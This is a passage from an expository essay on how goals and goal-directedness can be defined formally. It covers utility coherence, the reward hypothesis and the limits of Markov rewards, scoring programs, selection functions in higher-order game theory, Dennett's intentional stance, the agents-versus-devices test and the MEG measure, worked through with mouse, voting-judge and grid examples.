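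The other repair is to penalise complicated utility functions. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. He proposes asking whether utility maximisation is the simplest good explanation of the behaviour. The trivial utility function does badly by this standard because it contains a complete copy of the policy.

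This excludes most policies. Suppose a maze has 100 junctions, and the mouse can turn left or right at each one. There are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and listing the turns of a typical one takes 100 binary digits. If the mouse always takes the shortest route to the cheese, a map of the maze and "1 for reaching the cheese" can replace the list. Few policies can be shortened like this, because there are fewer than 2⁹⁰ descriptions with under 90 binary digits. Even if each described a different policy, they would cover fewer than one policy in 1,000.

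A simple utility function is not enough to show that the mouse has a goal, since "1 for each left turn" is very simple and makes "always go left" optimal. A better objection to this utility function is that "always go left" is just as short, so the utility function explains nothing that the policy doesn't. The test then compares two explanations, and its result depends on the language they are written in and on assumptions about what the mouse knows.

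### Can a sum of rewards express every goal?

In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward a more specific claim, the reward hypothesis, in which the utility function is a sum of rewards. (The claim that reward is enough to produce intelligence is a separate one.) Rewards usually depend only on the current situation and the action the system takes in it, and researchers call such rewards "Markov".

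If a goal is just a single policy that someone wants a system to follow, the hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a reward of +1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. This construction works whenever the policy is deterministic and needs no memory, but it has the same fault as the trivial utility function.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, argue that describing a task usually takes more than naming one best policy. In a small grid with a fire in one square and a goal in another, walking into the fire is worse than standing still, although neither is best. They therefore let a task be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories of a fixed length. For each kind, they find tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also give efficient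 methods for deciding whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment, and for finding one if it does.

Bowling and colleagues worked out which goals the hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories. One policy is preferred to another if, from some point onwards, the histories it leads to are preferred. If reward may depend on the whole history, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough to guarantee that rewards can express the goal. Each step's reward is then the change in utility at that step. Suppose a mouse's history has a utility of 0 at the start, then 2, 1 and 5 after its first three steps. The rewards are 2, −1 and 4, which add up to the final utility of 5. However, calculating the rewards requires remembering the whole history.

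For rewards that depend only on the current step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. Take a step *t* and two possible continuations, A and B. The agent's preference for "*t* then A" over "*t* then B" must be γ times as strong as its preference for A over B. Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step but not on what follows it. In terms of utility:

u(*t* then A) − u(*t* then B) = γ × [u(A) − u(B)]

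Moving the terms around gives

u(*t* then A) − γu(A) = u(*t* then B) − γu(B).

The two sides have the same form, one with A and the other with B, so this quantity is the same for every continuation. It therefore depends only on *t* and can serve as the reward for that step. The utility of a history is then the reward for its first step plus γ times the utility of the rest. Repeating this for each later step turns the utility into a sum of rewards, in which later rewards may count for less.

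Bowling and colleagues prove that the reward hypothesis is true if and only if every goal satisfies all five axioms. There are reasons to doubt that every goal satisfies each of the more demanding ones. Someone who cares about both justice and mercy may have no settled way to compare them, which violates completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that accepting the hypothesis rules out goals with incomparable or incommensurable values.

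Goals with a fixed limit can violate independence. Suppose a self-driving taxi should save as much time as possible while keeping the chance of an accident below 1%. A slow route saves 10 minutes with a 0.5% risk, and a fast route saves 30 minutes with a 1.5% risk, so the taxi should take the slow one. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi goes out at all. The risks halve to 0.25% and 0.75%, so both routes are within the limit, and the fast one is now better because it saves 15 minutes on average compared with 5. Adding the same coin toss to both options reversed the preference, which violates independence. The hypothesis is about all goals, so it has to cover this one even if a sensible designer would weigh accidents against time saved instead of setting a limit.

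### Doing the same thing in both rooms

The fifth axiom fails for some simple goals. Suppose a system goes through two rooms, turning left or right in each, and its task is to turn the same way in both. Only left-left and right-right are acceptable. No reward function that scores each step separately can express this task.

Let r₁(L) and r₁(R) be the rewards for turning left and right in the first room, and r₂(L) and r₂(R) the rewards in the second. Any discount for the later step can be part of the second pair. The four policies have these totals:

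| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Left-left | r₁(L) + r₂(L) |
| Right-right | r₁(R) + r₂(R) |
| Left-right | r₁(L) + r₂(R) |
| Right-left | r₁(R) + r₂(L) |

The totals for left-left and right-right add up to the sum of all four rewards. The totals for left-right and right-left do too, so the two pairs have the same sum.

Suppose that left-left and right-right are both optimal, with a total of V each. The totals for left-right and right-left must then also add up to 2V. Neither can exceed V, the highest possible total, so each must equal V, and both policies are optimal too. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal as well.

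Requiring only that each acceptable policy beat each unacceptable one doesn't help, because the acceptable pair would then have a larger sum than the unacceptable pair, and the sums are equal. Abel and colleagues show that this weaker requirement helps with some other tasks. For example, if only right-right is unacceptable, a reward of 1 for each left turn and 0 for each right turn gives totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0, which puts right-right last.

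The proof also covers a system that keeps moving between the two rooms, as long as its turns don't affect when it visits each one. The only change is that each reward counts several times. Bowling and colleagues discuss the opposite task, in which the system must turn a different way in each room, and the same proof works with the pairs exchanged. They trace the failure to the fifth axiom. After turning left in the first room, the system prefers to turn left in the second, and after turning right it prefers to turn right. No single γ for each first step can produce that reversal.

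The problem goes away if the description of the second room includes which way the system turned in the first, because a reward of 1 for a matching turn then expresses the task exactly. The proof therefore shows a limit on what rewards can express for a given description of the situation. A designer can always add more of the past to that description, and if it includes the whole history, the four original axioms are enough.

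Memory doesn't solve every problem of this kind. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider tasks with several rewards, and require the combined reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best. They prove that a single Markov reward can do this only if it is a weighted sum of the separate ones. This rules out maximising the smallest of several totals, and giving one reward absolute priority over another.

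They also describe "modal" tasks, which concern what the system could have done. For example, a robot may be instructed to make sure it can always return to its starting point. Two robots could follow the same route, one with a clear way back and the other with a locked door behind it. Only the first has followed its instructions, but a record of their movements alone doesn't show which robot that is.

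### Goals as programs

People often set themselves goals that depend on the past. Gareth Wild, for example, decided to park in every space of a supermarket car park. Parking in a given space brings him closer to his goal only if he hasn't parked there before, so a fixed reward for each space would not represent his goal correctly.

In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) give Wild's project as an example of what ordinary models of goals miss. They placed participants in a computer simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to invent a single-player game with a way to keep score. The researchers translated the resulting 98 games by hand into short programs. Each program reads the sequence of situations and actions from a stretch of play, checks which conditions the play satisfied, and calculates a score.

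The conditions can include words like "then" and "until", which connect events at different times. One participant's game was to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. The program has to check where the player stood, follow the block until it lands, and confirm that nothing broke. The two-room task is easy to write in this form because the program can compare the second turn with the first.

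The games reused many of the same structures. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 different structures, of which the five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences and half appeared only once. The games also reflected common sense about objects. Participants threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls.

Davidson and colleagues then built a model to invent new games. They trained it to distinguish the human games from copies in which they had replaced parts at random, and an evolutionary search used what it had learned to produce 2,000 varied programs. Some programs "matched" a human game in the broad features that the search used to keep its results varied. Others combined those features in ways that no human game did.

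A hundred new participants rated human and machine-made games on seven qualities, including how fun, creative and human-like they were, without knowing which games were which. Across 892 evaluations, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the human games and the matched machine-made games on any quality. Raters found the unmatched games harder to understand and less fun than the human games, and less human-like than either of the other groups. Some unmatched games combined sensible parts that had little to do with each other, such as throwing a golf ball and arranging blocks.

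These ratings support the idea that programs can capture much of what makes a goal seem human. They are weaker evidence that people represent goals as programs, since raters judged only the finished games. The experiment also asked for games with scores, which suits a format that produces scores. Other goals, such as being a good friend, may not involve anything similar to count.

A program that scores whole histories can express more than a Markov reward can. It can require events to happen in order, count only new achievements, or give less credit for each extra success, which makes a player cautious about risk. It still gives each history a single number, so it can't express the absolute priority of one goal over another, or values that someone can't compare. It also can't distinguish a robot with a locked door behind it from one with a clear way back, unless the history records the door.

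The same freedom allows a program to give one point for obeying an arbitrary policy and zero for anything else, so the triviality problem returns. The human games, by contrast, had short programs that reused the same few parts, and many different ways of playing could earn a high score.

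## Can a goal be defined without maximising anything?

Utility functions, rewards and scoring programs all assign numbers to what happens, and a system with a goal tries to get the highest number. A goal can also be defined more abstractly, without numbers, as a rule that takes the map from choices to outcomes and returns the choices that count as good.

The computer scientists Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva developed this idea in proof theory, the branch of logic that studies mathematical proofs. Certain complex proofs work as programs that find equilibria of generalised games. Oliva, Jules Hedges and three economists then applied the idea to decisions and games. The idea covers far more than utility maximisation, which raises the question of how general a definition can be before it excludes nothing.

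### Contexts, quantifiers and selection functions

Let X be the set of an agent's choices and R the set of possible outcomes. A context is a function p: X → R, which gives the outcome of each choice. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of booking a flight, where X is the set of available flights. If the traveller cares only about cost, the context is the price list. If the traveller also cares about changing planes, each outcome is a price paired with a number of stops.

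Two kinds of function take the whole context as their input:

- A quantifier, φ: (X → R) → P(R), returns the outcomes that the agent counts as good.
- A selection function, ε: (X → R) → P(X), returns the choices that the agent counts as good.

P(R) is the set of all subsets of R, so a quantifier can return several good outcomes at once. Likewise, P(X) allows several good choices. The name "quantifier" comes from logic, where "for all" and "there exists" take a property and return true or false.

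For the mouse, X is {left, right} and R is {cheese, no cheese}. When the cheese is on the left, p(left) = cheese and p(right) = no cheese. The mouse's quantifier returns {cheese} and its selection function returns {left}. If someone moves the cheese to the right, p changes and the same selection function returns {right}.

A selection function "attains" a quantifier if good choices always lead to good outcomes:

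if x ∈ ε(p), then p(x) ∈ φ(p).

An agent may have no choice that achieves its goal. For example, it might count an outcome as good only if it receives a million dollars, when none of its choices leads to that. The same is true of the salmon whose home stream has dried up. A quantifier can represent the salmon's goal by returning {home stream} in every context, but no selection function that always returns at least one choice can attain that quantifier. Hedges and his co-authors mostly assume that an agent always has at least one good choice, so their salmon would need a fallback such as "get as close as possible".

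Maximising is the special case in which outcomes are numbers and the selection function is

argmax(p) = {x ∈ X : p(x) ≥ p(x′) for every x′ in X}.

The matching quantifier, max, returns the highest number available. If three flights cost £90, £120 and £90, and the traveller's utility is minus the price, argmax returns both £90 flights.

### Goals other than getting the most

Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. She would rather have the egg plus a dollar than the egg alone, but she still has no preference between the egg plus a dollar and the album. No utility function matches these preferences, but she still has a selection function, which returns every choice whose outcome is not worse than any other available outcome. Offered all three options, she counts the album and the egg plus a dollar as good and rejects the egg alone.

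*Higher-Order Decision Theory* also gives the example of a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine. He picks the £30 bottle when the others cost £20 and £50. If a £70 bottle is added, he picks the £50 one, although the £30 one is still available. No single ranking of the bottles produces both choices. An economist could still describe him as maximising utility by making "second on this list" part of the outcome and giving it a utility of 1. Hedges and colleagues accept that this gives the same choices, but object that it changes the causal account of how the diner makes them.

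The economist Herbert Simon described people as "satisficing", or settling for something good enough. The obvious selection function for this returns every choice whose outcome reaches some threshold, or every choice if none does. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* has a stranger version, in which the agent has one ideal move and accepts any outcome close enough to that move's outcome. The accompanying selection function returns the ideal move in every context. This agent would tolerate a near miss but never chooses one, so the threshold version seems closer to what Simon meant.

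Selection functions can also depend on how an outcome comes about. An honest agent maximises its income over legal choices only. A less honest agent does the same unless the best illegal choice pays more than some threshold, in which case it maximises over all choices. With a threshold of £1,000, it prefers £100 earned legally to £150 from a fraud, but not to £5,000 from a fraud. The honest agent's selection function also describes a golfer who wants to get the ball in the hole using only permitted strokes.

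Most of these agents still maximise something, if only within limits. A clearer exception is the fixed-point agent, who wants its choice to equal the outcome. Here X and R are the same set, and

fix(p) = {x ∈ X : p(x) = x},

or all of X if no choice equals its own outcome. The agent doesn't rank the outcomes at all.

### Three judges

Suppose three judges vote for contestant A or B, and the majority wins. Judge 1 wants A to win. Judges 2 and 3 don't care who wins, but each wants to have voted for the winner. In *Higher-Order Game Theory* (2015), Hedges, Oliva and colleagues call the last two "Keynesian", after the beauty contest that the economist John Maynard Keynes used as an example.

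Each judge's context depends on the other two votes. If the others split, the judge's own vote decides the result, so p(A) = A and p(B) = B. Both votes are fixed points, so a Keynesian judge is happy with either. If the others both vote A, A wins regardless, so p(A) = p(B) = A. The only fixed point is A, so a Keynesian judge should vote A. Judge 1 should vote A when the others split and is indifferent when they agree.

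A selection equilibrium is a combination of votes in which each judge's vote is a good choice, given the other two votes. A quantifier equilibrium requires only that the winner be a good outcome for each judge, given the other two votes.

| Votes of judges 1, 2 and 3 | Winner | Judges with a bad vote | Selection equilibrium? | Quantifier equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | A | None | Yes | Yes |
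| AAB | A | 3 | No | Yes |
| ABA | A | 2 | No | Yes |
| ABB | B | None | Yes | Yes |
| BAA | A | None | Yes | Yes |
| BAB | B | 1 and 2 | No | No |
| BBA | B | 1 and 3 | No | No |
| BBB | B | None | Yes | Yes |

The selection equilibria are the four combinations in which judges 2 and 3 agree. B wins in two of them, although nobody prefers B. In BAA and BBB, judge 1 votes against the contestant he prefers, but his vote doesn't change the result because the other two agree.

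The AAB row shows why the two kinds of equilibrium differ. Judge 3 has voted for the loser, which she wanted to avoid. But A would have won however she voted, so A is the only outcome her quantifier can return, and she counts as satisfied under the quantifier equilibrium. Her goal concerns the relation between her vote and the winner, which can't be determined from the winner alone.

For utility maximisers, the two kinds of equilibrium always coincide, because argmax treats choices with the same outcome alike. They can differ for other goals. If all three judges want to have voted for the winner, all eight combinations of votes are quantifier equilibria, but only AAA and BBB are selection equilibria. If all three are "punks" who want to be in the minority, the selection equilibria are the six split votes. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues report in *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems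 and Games* (2018) that they had missed the difference until they wrote a program that checked every combination of strategies.

### Players who take turns

The judges vote at the same time. When players take turns and can see earlier moves, an operation called the "product" can combine their selection functions into one for the whole game. *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions* (Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, 2018) describes the product and its limits.

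Take two players whose selection functions, ε and δ, each return a single choice. If the first player chooses x and the second chooses y, the outcome is q(x, y). The product has three steps:

1. For each possible first move x, find the second player's reply, f(x) = δ(y ↦ q(x, y)). The arrow means "the function that takes y to q(x, y)", which is the second player's context.
2. Find the first player's move when those replies will follow, a = ε(x ↦ q(x, f(x))).
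3. Return the pair (a, f(a)).

Here is an example with two maximisers, in which each cell gives the first player's payoff and then the second's:

| First player's move | Second player goes up | Second player goes down |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Right | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The second player would answer left with down and right with up. The first player's context therefore maps left to 1 and right to 2, so she goes right and he goes up. She would prefer the 3 in the top left corner, but if she went left, he would go down.

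This is backward induction, the standard method of solving such games by working back from the last move. Repeating the product handles any finite number of rounds. When every player maximises, the resulting moves are those of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is best from every position, including positions the players never reach. The method also extends to infinitely many rounds if the outcome function is continuous, which roughly means that sufficiently distant moves have little effect. Bolt and colleagues quote a standard textbook's claim that backward induction cannot do this.

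The same product appears outside game theory. *A Game-Theoretic Computational Interpretation of Proofs in Classical Analysis* (2012) mentions the example of backtracking, in which a search program abandons a dead end and returns to an earlier choice. In *The Herbrand Functional Interpretation of the Double Negation Shift* (2014), Escardó and Oliva connect the product to bar recursion, which logicians use to extract programs from proofs.

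Ties cause a problem. Suppose the first player can stop and get 0, or continue and let the second player decide whether she gets 1 or −1. The second player doesn't care which she gets. It is reasonable for her to stop if he would choose −1 and to continue if he would choose 1, so a complete list of subgame-perfect plays includes both "stop" and "continue, 1".

The version of the product that returns sets of plays can't produce this list. It pairs each good first move with every good reply, so if it includes "continue, 1" it must also include "continue, −1", where the first player has guessed wrong. Bolt and colleagues prove that a product can give exactly the subgame-perfect plays in every two-round game only if the first player has no preferences about outcomes. With other selection functions, it gives the plays that remain after removing strategies certain to do worse than an alternative,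 a weaker standard of good play.

### Learners and controllers

Open games extend the idea to pieces of games. Each piece has connections through which information enters and leaves, so modellers can join pieces end to end or side by side. *From open learners to open games* (Hedges, 2019) notes an unexpected similarity to "open learners", machine-learning components that fit together in the same ways. *Backprop as Functor* (2017) explains that every such learner is a special kind of open game. The learner's update rule takes the place of a player's best response.

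In *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues (2021) put both into one framework using category theory, the mathematics of how structures and processes combine. A process in this framework receives an input from its environment and a setting from a controller. It sends an output to the environment, which returns feedback, and some of that feedback reaches the controller.

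In a neural network, the settings are numerical weights, and the feedback is the rate at which the error changes as each weight increases. The usual controller is gradient descent, which moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. If a weight is 2, its feedback is 3 and the step size is 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7. For a game player, the setting is a strategy and the feedback is a payoff, and a selection function determines which strategies satisfy the player. For a thermostat, the setting is the heater's switch and the feedback is the room's temperature.

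The framework separates the decisions in a game from the agents who make them. Capucci and colleagues illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Two separate maximisers both defect, because defecting gives each a higher payoff whatever the other does. Under the same rules and payoffs, a single agent who makes both decisions and maximises the total cooperates twice, because the total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does.

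*Cyber Kittens, or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics* (2021) treats statistical methods such as maximum likelihood estimation as games of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024) describes the framework as a general foundation for studying controlled processes, with uses including deep learning and software engineering.

### Does every goal-directed process fit?

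A selection function can describe almost anything once someone has specified the choices and the outcomes. For a ball in a bowl, the choices could be the places where it might come to rest, and the outcome of each could be its height. The selection function that returns the lowest place then describes the ball correctly in any bowl with a single dip. For a growing embryo, the choices could be the places each cell might move to, and the outcome could be the finished body.

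But nothing in the mathematics justifies calling these things choices. A definition of this kind specifies what a goal is for something that already has choices, and leaves open which physical systems have any. Capucci and colleagues note in a footnote that agency belongs to the model of a system, not to the system. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, the modeller decides whether one agent or two are making the decisions. So the framework can describe every goal-directed process, but it can describe the ball just as well, and it doesn't distinguish between them.

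A selection function can also be any rule that maps contexts to choices. The mouse has four possible contexts, with cheese on the left, on the right, on both sides or on neither. In each one, the function can return left, right or both, which makes 3⁴ = 81 functions. If we see the mouse go left when the cheese is on the left, we can exclude only the 27 functions that return just "right" in that context. One of the remaining 54 describes a mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is.

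We could exclude functions that return the same choices in every context, since an agent described by one doesn't respond to outcomes. This would remove the mouse that always goes left and the satisficer with the ideal move, but keep the ball, whose resting place changes with the shape of the bowl. Only three of the 81 functions are constant, and many of the rest look nothing like a goal. One returns "right" when there is cheese on both sides and "left" otherwise.

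The definition excludes some behaviour when the choices and outcomes are fixed, because an agent must treat two situations alike if the same choices lead to the same outcomes. Suppose a mouse approaches cheese on Mondays and avoids it on Tuesdays. No selection function over {cheese, no cheese} predicts its moves, but one does if we add the day of the week to the outcomes. Utility functions have the same weakness, since any policy maximises some utility function if the outcomes are described in enough detail.

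### Back to utility, and the case for the detour

A theorem in *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* shows that if every player's selection function always returns at least one choice, the game can be converted into a utility-maximising game whose equilibria are exactly the selection equilibria of the original. In the new game, each player gets a utility of 1 if their choice is among those their selection function returns, given what the others have done, and 0 if it isn't.

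The proof is that nobody can do better if every player gets 1, and any player who gets 0 can get 1 by switching to a good choice. At least one good choice is always available, and switching doesn't change the player's context, which depends only on the other players' choices. So we can define a goal without mentioning maximisation, but some set of utility maximisers will always have the same equilibria. The conversion is also useful because a game defined by selection functions may have no equilibrium, whereas the converted version of a finite game always has one if players can choose at random between their strategies.

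Hedges and colleagues argue that the original description is still useful. To write down the judges' utilities, the modeller has to work out who wins in each of the eight cases and check each Keynesian judge's vote against the result. With 21 judges there are 2²¹ cases, more than two million, but the formula for a fixed-point judge stays the same. The original description also lets the modeller change one judge's goal without changing the rules or the other judges. Friends who want to choose the same restaurant have a version of the fixed-point goal too, which is hard to see in a table of ones and zeros.

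They also cite the economist Amartya Sen, who warned that a preference constructed to fit someone's behaviour "need not have any intuitive plausibility seen as preference". Sen was thinking of people who follow a moral rule and so end up with results they don't want. A utility function can reproduce their choices, but calling that function their goal would be misleading.

These arguments make a modest case for a good notation. Hedges and his co-authors say they are not trying to settle which kind of model suits which behaviour, and that the value of their framework will depend on finding interesting applications. Still, a compact selection function can give a testable prediction when the rules of a game change, which a table of utilities can't. Suppose the contestant with fewer votes now wins. The old table doesn't cover the new game, but a judge who still wants to have voted for the winner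 should now vote B whenever the other two vote A, and we could check whether she does.

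## How well does a goal have to predict behaviour?

A selection function or a utility function can describe almost any behaviour, but some of these descriptions are more useful than others. Knowing that a chess player wants to win helps us predict her moves in positions nobody has seen before. Saying that a ball wants to reach the bottom of a bowl adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity. Under several definitions, a system has a goal to the extent that supposing it has one helps us predict what it does.

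### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a system's behaviour, one of which is the intentional stance. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* gives the example of a rock sliding down a slope, whose path follows from gravity and friction. From the design stance, we assume that the system will do what it was built to do. We can predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing anything about its circuits.

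To take the intentional stance is to treat a system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then we predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. Dennett's usual example is a chess computer. Its opponent can't follow its millions of calculations, but can still predict that it will get its king out of check in the least damaging way.

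Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of what it means to say that someone has a belief. It could be like saying that they have a virus, which is an internal fact that an observer can guess at, or more like saying that they have style or talent, which is a matter of interpretation. A measure of predictive success can be used on either view, without settling whether there is any further fact to find.

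A harder problem for such a measure is that the intentional stance works on a thermostat. Bennett writes in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that we could say the thermostat closed its switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise the temperature. This explanation predicts the thermostat's behaviour perfectly, but so does the rule "close the switch below 65 degrees".

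Bennett, also a philosopher, therefore looks for unity. An animal may seek food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. A physiologist would probably find no feature that all these behaviours share and the animal's other behaviour lacks. Grouping them by their goal, getting food, allows predictions that would otherwise be impossible. A thermostat has one sensor and one switch, so a goal would group together very little.

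### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. It describes a system either as a "device", using a rule that maps past inputs and outputs to the next output, or as an "agent", using the function the system optimises. Every system can be described both ways, so the calculation compares which description predicts its behaviour better.

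They borrow three examples from Dennett. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, whereas saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe by its mechanism or by its goal. The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. The intentional stance can therefore suit a system that only reacts to the current position.

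The calculation has three steps:

1. List the possible devices and give each a weight. Work out how probable each one makes the observed actions, given what the system observed, and take the weighted average. Call this D.
2. List the possible goals and give each a weight. For each goal, work out the best action in every situation, and assume that the system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake with probability ε. Average over all values of ε from 0 to 1, and then over the goals. Call this A.
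3. Give "agent" and "device" a prior probability of one half each. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is A / (A + D).

We can try this on the mouse. Suppose it makes ten runs, five with the cheese on each side, and gets the cheese every time. If its goal is the cheese, the probability of ten correct moves is (1 − ε)¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over all values of ε. A device needs a separate rule for each side. If we start with no idea how often it goes left when the cheese is on the left, the probability of five lefts in a row is 1/6. The same applies to the right, so D is 1/36. The probability that the mouse is an agent is

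(1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36) = 36/47 ≈ 0.77.

If the mouse always goes left, D is still 1/36, because a device can follow "left" in both situations as easily as any other pair of rules. But an agent that wants the cheese would have to make five mistakes in exactly these places, which has an average probability of 1/2,772. The probability that this mouse is an agent is about 0.01.

The cheese-seeking mouse scores well because one goal replaces two rules. This is Bennett's unity condition in numerical form. The advantage over separate rules would be larger if the goal covered more situations.

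Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle could respond only to its last move and to what was directly in front of it, which could be a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons. This gives 24 situations and more than 10¹⁴ possible sets of rules. As an agent, it could have only one of four goals, one for each balloon. The experimenters chose the triangle's path themselves and calculated minus the natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower score means a better prediction:

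| Path of the triangle | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
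| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

These values are logarithms, so the gap of 6.85 for the magenta balloon corresponds to odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow route to the blue balloon also counts as the behaviour of an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and few simple rules would have led there at all.

Some of the other results depend on which hypotheses were available. For the path that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change occasionally. If the goal had to stay fixed, the agent hypothesis would score 92.14 and the test would clearly favour the device hypothesis. They also point out that the triangle that turns at walls might "want to avoid walls", but this wasn't one of the four goals available. The test therefore shows only that a simple rule predicts the triangle's path better than wanting a balloon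 does.

The random path shows a different weakness, which is that the method has only two options, so one of them has to look likely even if both predict badly. The method gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, even though treating all four directions as equally likely at every step would score 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, better than either description.

Outside a small grid, nobody can list the devices and goals by hand. One alternative is to allow every computer program as a device and give shorter programs more weight. But some of those programs consist of a general-purpose planner with a goal attached, so a device can imitate any agent with a fixed amount of extra code. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computation time. Because this penalty doesn't apply to agents' planning, almost anything might then look like an agent. To compensate, the researchers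 suggest, for example, doubling the penalty for complicated goals. The theory doesn't require that particular correction, and they describe the resulting probability as subjective.

Their model of mistakes is also crude, because it treats every wrong action as equally likely. An amateur chess player often overlooks a trap six moves deep but rarely gives away her queen for nothing, so the kinds of mistakes she makes are evidence that she is trying to win.

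### The most random policy with a given level of success

MacDermott and colleagues keep the idea that a goal should predict behaviour, but they model mistakes differently and compare the prediction with chance rather than with a mechanical description. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), gives a degree of goal-directedness towards a particular utility function.

To calculate it:

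1. Choose which of the system's actions to treat as decisions, and choose a utility function U.
2. Find every level of expected utility that some policy could attain. For the mouse, with +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, these are all the numbers from −1 to 1.
3. For each level, find the most random policy that attains it.
4. From this set, pick the policy that best predicts what the system actually does. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the system's actions.
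5. Subtract the score of someone who treats all actions as equally likely.

For a policy π, this gives

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( log π′(action) − log(1 / number of actions) ) ].

The maximum is over the most random policies π′, the sum is over the system's decisions, and E_π is the average when the system follows π.

A mouse can get an expected utility of 0.6 by going towards the cheese 80% of the time, whether the cheese is on the left or the right. It can also get 0.6 by always finding the cheese on the left and finding it 60% of the time on the right. The utility function gives us no reason to expect that difference between left and right, so the third step uses the more random policy, which assumes only that the mouse is after the cheese and has a certain level of success. Because the step covers every level of success, a system can count as having a goal even if it is bad at achieving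 it.

When there is only one decision, the most random policy for any level has a standard form. The probability of each action is proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of the action).

β is called the rationality parameter. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely. As β rises, better actions become more likely, until at infinity the policy always chooses the best one. Serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones, which fits the amateur chess player better than a fixed rate of random errors would.

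### A mouse that is right four times in five

Take a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The policy that predicts it best has β = log 2 (all the logarithms here are natural ones). The weight for going towards the cheese is then exp(log 2) = 2, and the weight for going away is exp(−log 2) = 1/2. The probability of going towards the cheese is

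2 / (2 + 1/2) = 0.8,

which matches the mouse exactly. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Someone guessing by tossing a coin would score log(1/2) ≈ −0.69. The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the best β is infinite, and the policy predicts every move with certainty. The policy's score is log 1 = 0, so the MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, and no policy in the set predicts its moves better than chance, so its MEG with respect to the cheese is 0.

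MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as how much evidence the behaviour provides for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Each run by the perfect mouse doubles the odds, so ten runs make them 1,024 to 1. For the mouse that is right 80% of the time, a typical run multiplies the odds by only about 1.2.

When there are many decisions, a computer can work backwards from the last step to find the policy for a given β. It then compares that policy's expected utility with the system's, raising β if the system does better and lowering it if the system does worse. In the problems for which MacDermott and colleagues give this method, there is only one peak, where the two expected utilities are equal.

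### Three guarantees

MEG has three properties that we would want from a measure of this kind.

Multiplying every utility by the same nonzero number or adding a constant to all of them leaves MEG unchanged. Doubling the utilities, for example, just halves the best β. If we used a simpler method that fixes β at 1, the scale would matter. The perfect mouse would get an average log-probability of −0.13 if the cheese is worth 1, and −0.018 if we doubled the utilities, so it would look more goal-directed because we changed the units.

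MEG is at least 0, the score for acting completely at random. For one decision, it is at most the logarithm of the number of actions, and for several decisions these maximums add up. A system reaches the maximum if its policy is the only optimal one. Larger problems therefore allow higher scores, so we can't directly compare scores from different problems. A perfect player of matching pennies would score 0, because the best strategy in that game is to be unpredictable.

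Finally, a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't influence. If a mouse's movements have no effect on the weather, every policy gives the same expected utility for sunshine. The set then contains only the random policy, so the mouse's MEG for sunshine is 0.

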